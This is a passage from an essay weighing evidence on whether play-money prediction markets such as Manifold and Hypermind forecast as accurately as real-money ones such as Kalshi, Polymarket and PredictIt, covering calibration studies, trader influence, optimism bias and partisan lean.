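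*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared the play-money market NewsFutures with the real-money market Tradesports on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. The last prices before noon on game day had a Brier score of 0.219 in both markets. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures was in 11th place and Tradesports in 12th.

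Tradesports, the real-money market, was small, with an average of only $7,530 in trades per contract. Traders on NewsFutures, the play-money site, could look up bookmakers' odds, so they had access to information from real-money betting. The two sites' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, so NewsFutures wasn't simply copying Tradesports, but professional gamblers may have paid for much of the research behind both sets of prices.

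If so, play money should do worse where no public odds exist. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, summarise a 2005 study by Rosenbloom and Notz that found this pattern. Real-money markets were no better than play-money markets at predicting team sports, but significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and at predicting a small set of other events that included politics. Rosenbloom and Notz suggest that people with private knowledge use it where they can profit.

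Gruca and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between play-money and real-money forecasts of 19 films' box-office takings. Forecasts from the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange were off by 31% on average, and those from small real-money markets at Iowa by 41%. The stakes at Iowa were tiny, and in about half of its markets all the traders were business students who had received $5 or $10 to trade with. We can therefore infer little from this result about markets where someone could win thousands.

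### Today's play-money sites

Servan-Schreiber now runs Hypermind, a play-money site that mostly covers politics and economics. Hypermind (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.119 across 1,141 of its markets. After an adjustment for the mix of subjects, Polymarket scores 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151. But the three sites had very few questions in common, and Hypermind's score averages every day of a market's life, while the other two scores use only the midpoint. Hypermind claims only that its accuracy is in the same range as theirs.

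Servan-Schreiber's other comparison does use the same events for each market. He reports that Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair across the Brexit vote, Trump's nomination and election in 2016, and Emmanuel Macron's election in France in 2017. At least two of those four results were upsets, on which any market that was less sure of the favourite would score better. The two margins imply that PredictIt, with its $850 cap, did about as well as uncapped Betfair.

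Brier.fyi, a website with no ties to any exchange, groups markets on the same question. *Calibration City*, by the site's developer, wasabipesto, reports that no site was best at everything across 931 matched markets. Kalshi led by a few percent overall, and Manifold, which uses play money, ranked low. This is modest evidence in favour of real money, from a fairer comparison than Hypermind's.

Manifold's prices are nonetheless well calibrated by the time its markets close. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, checked 6,272 Manifold markets on outside events and found that final prices overstated the chance of Yes by only 0.9 percentage points. Many of the outcomes were nearly certain by then, but the gap was only 1.2 points even in markets that closed between 20% and 80%. Good calibration doesn't seem to require a large crowd, since it stops improving somewhere between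 10 and 20 traders, according to Manifold's *Calibration*.

Early prices are much worse. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that prices were about 8 points too high on average three days after a market opened, but only 1 point too high three days before it ended. Part of the early error comes from 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved Yes. The analysis also left out markets that turned out to be short-lived or to have fewer than three traders in total, which nobody could have known at the time. Its author accepted that leaving them out could bias the results.

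### Earning influence, and getting it free

Play money may have an advantage because traders become rich on a play-money site mainly by trading well there, whereas a rich partisan can bring millions of dollars to Polymarket from another career. Some NewsFutures traders built up 20,000 times the starting allowance. Under the logarithmic formula, one such trader has as much influence on the price as 20,000 newcomers.

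Traders seek this influence partly for bragging rights and sometimes for small prizes. Hypermind has paid out €72,000 over 12 years, or about €63 per market. That is far less than the $5,900 a sponsor would have to risk to make one day's research worthwhile, so Hypermind's traders must be working mostly for pleasure or reputation.

If play money steadily moves to the best forecasters, prices should become more accurate as a site ages. Gruca and colleagues looked for this in the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts for more than 500 films from 1999 to 2002 and found no significant improvement. They suggest that an influx of less knowledgeable traders may have offset the gains.

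Free money also keeps bad forecasters in the market. NewsFutures topped up the account of anyone whose balance fell too low. Hypermind gives no refills, so its losing traders lose their influence. On Kalshi, a trader who wants more influence has to find proportionally more money. Manifold (2025) offered each new account 1,000 mana to trade with, so a partisan who managed to open 20 accounts would have as much to bet as an honest trader who had multiplied the starting balance twentyfold.

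Play-money markets are also weak on distant questions. Few people will study an event two years away to earn a little more mana when it settles, especially if they could use the same mana on this week's questions. In the Manifold analysis, prices in the first days of a market with a year to run gave almost no information beyond how often such questions resolve Yes. Distant events are also harder to predict, so low rewards may not be the main cause. Asterisk found that on Kalshi and Polymarket, heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which suggests that money may matter most for long-running questions.

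Play-money prices can also be slow to recover after a bet moves them. Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets on Manifold and could still see the effects 60 days later.

### Hope and party in play-money prices

Prices can be too optimistic even when traders use play money. Chen and colleagues also studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. These markets resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, and 9.4 points less often when the price was between 20% and 80%. The bias also appeared in markets where the person asking never traded, so that person's own bets weren't the cause.

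Prices weren't too high when Yes meant something unwelcome, such as falling ill. This suggests that traders shared the hopes of the person the market was about, much as partisans share a candidate's. But traders who had dealt with that person before were no better or worse than strangers at picking the winning side, and strangers may have taken a stated plan at face value. Much of the correction to high prices came late, from the person themselves, who knew, for example, how their thesis was going. These markets typically had nine other traders, and nobody could make real money by finding out more.

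None of these studies compares how far play-money and real-money prices lean towards a party. The closest evidence is from October 2022, before the midterms, when Manifold's estimate of the Republicans' chance of winning the Senate was 5 points above FiveThirtyEight's and PredictIt's was 17 points above, according to *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022). Real-money markets generally gave Republicans better odds than play-money sites did.

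Democrats kept the Senate, so the play-money sites' forecasts looked better afterwards. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* ranked Manifold below FiveThirtyEight but above both Polymarket and PredictIt. The ranking's author estimated in a comment on Manifold that a similar comparison for 2024 would be about 80% chance and 20% skill, because so much depends on which way the polls miss. *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* notes that markets had also leaned more Republican than FiveThirtyEight in 2018 and 2020, and that this had helped them both times.

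The 12-point gap between Manifold and PredictIt doesn't depend on who won. It shows that a market can lean less towards a party even when its traders have no money at stake, but it doesn't show why. Manifold's traders may have had different politics or may have trusted FiveThirtyEight more. Their party registrations, like those researchers obtained for PredictIt's 2016 traders, would help distinguish these explanations.
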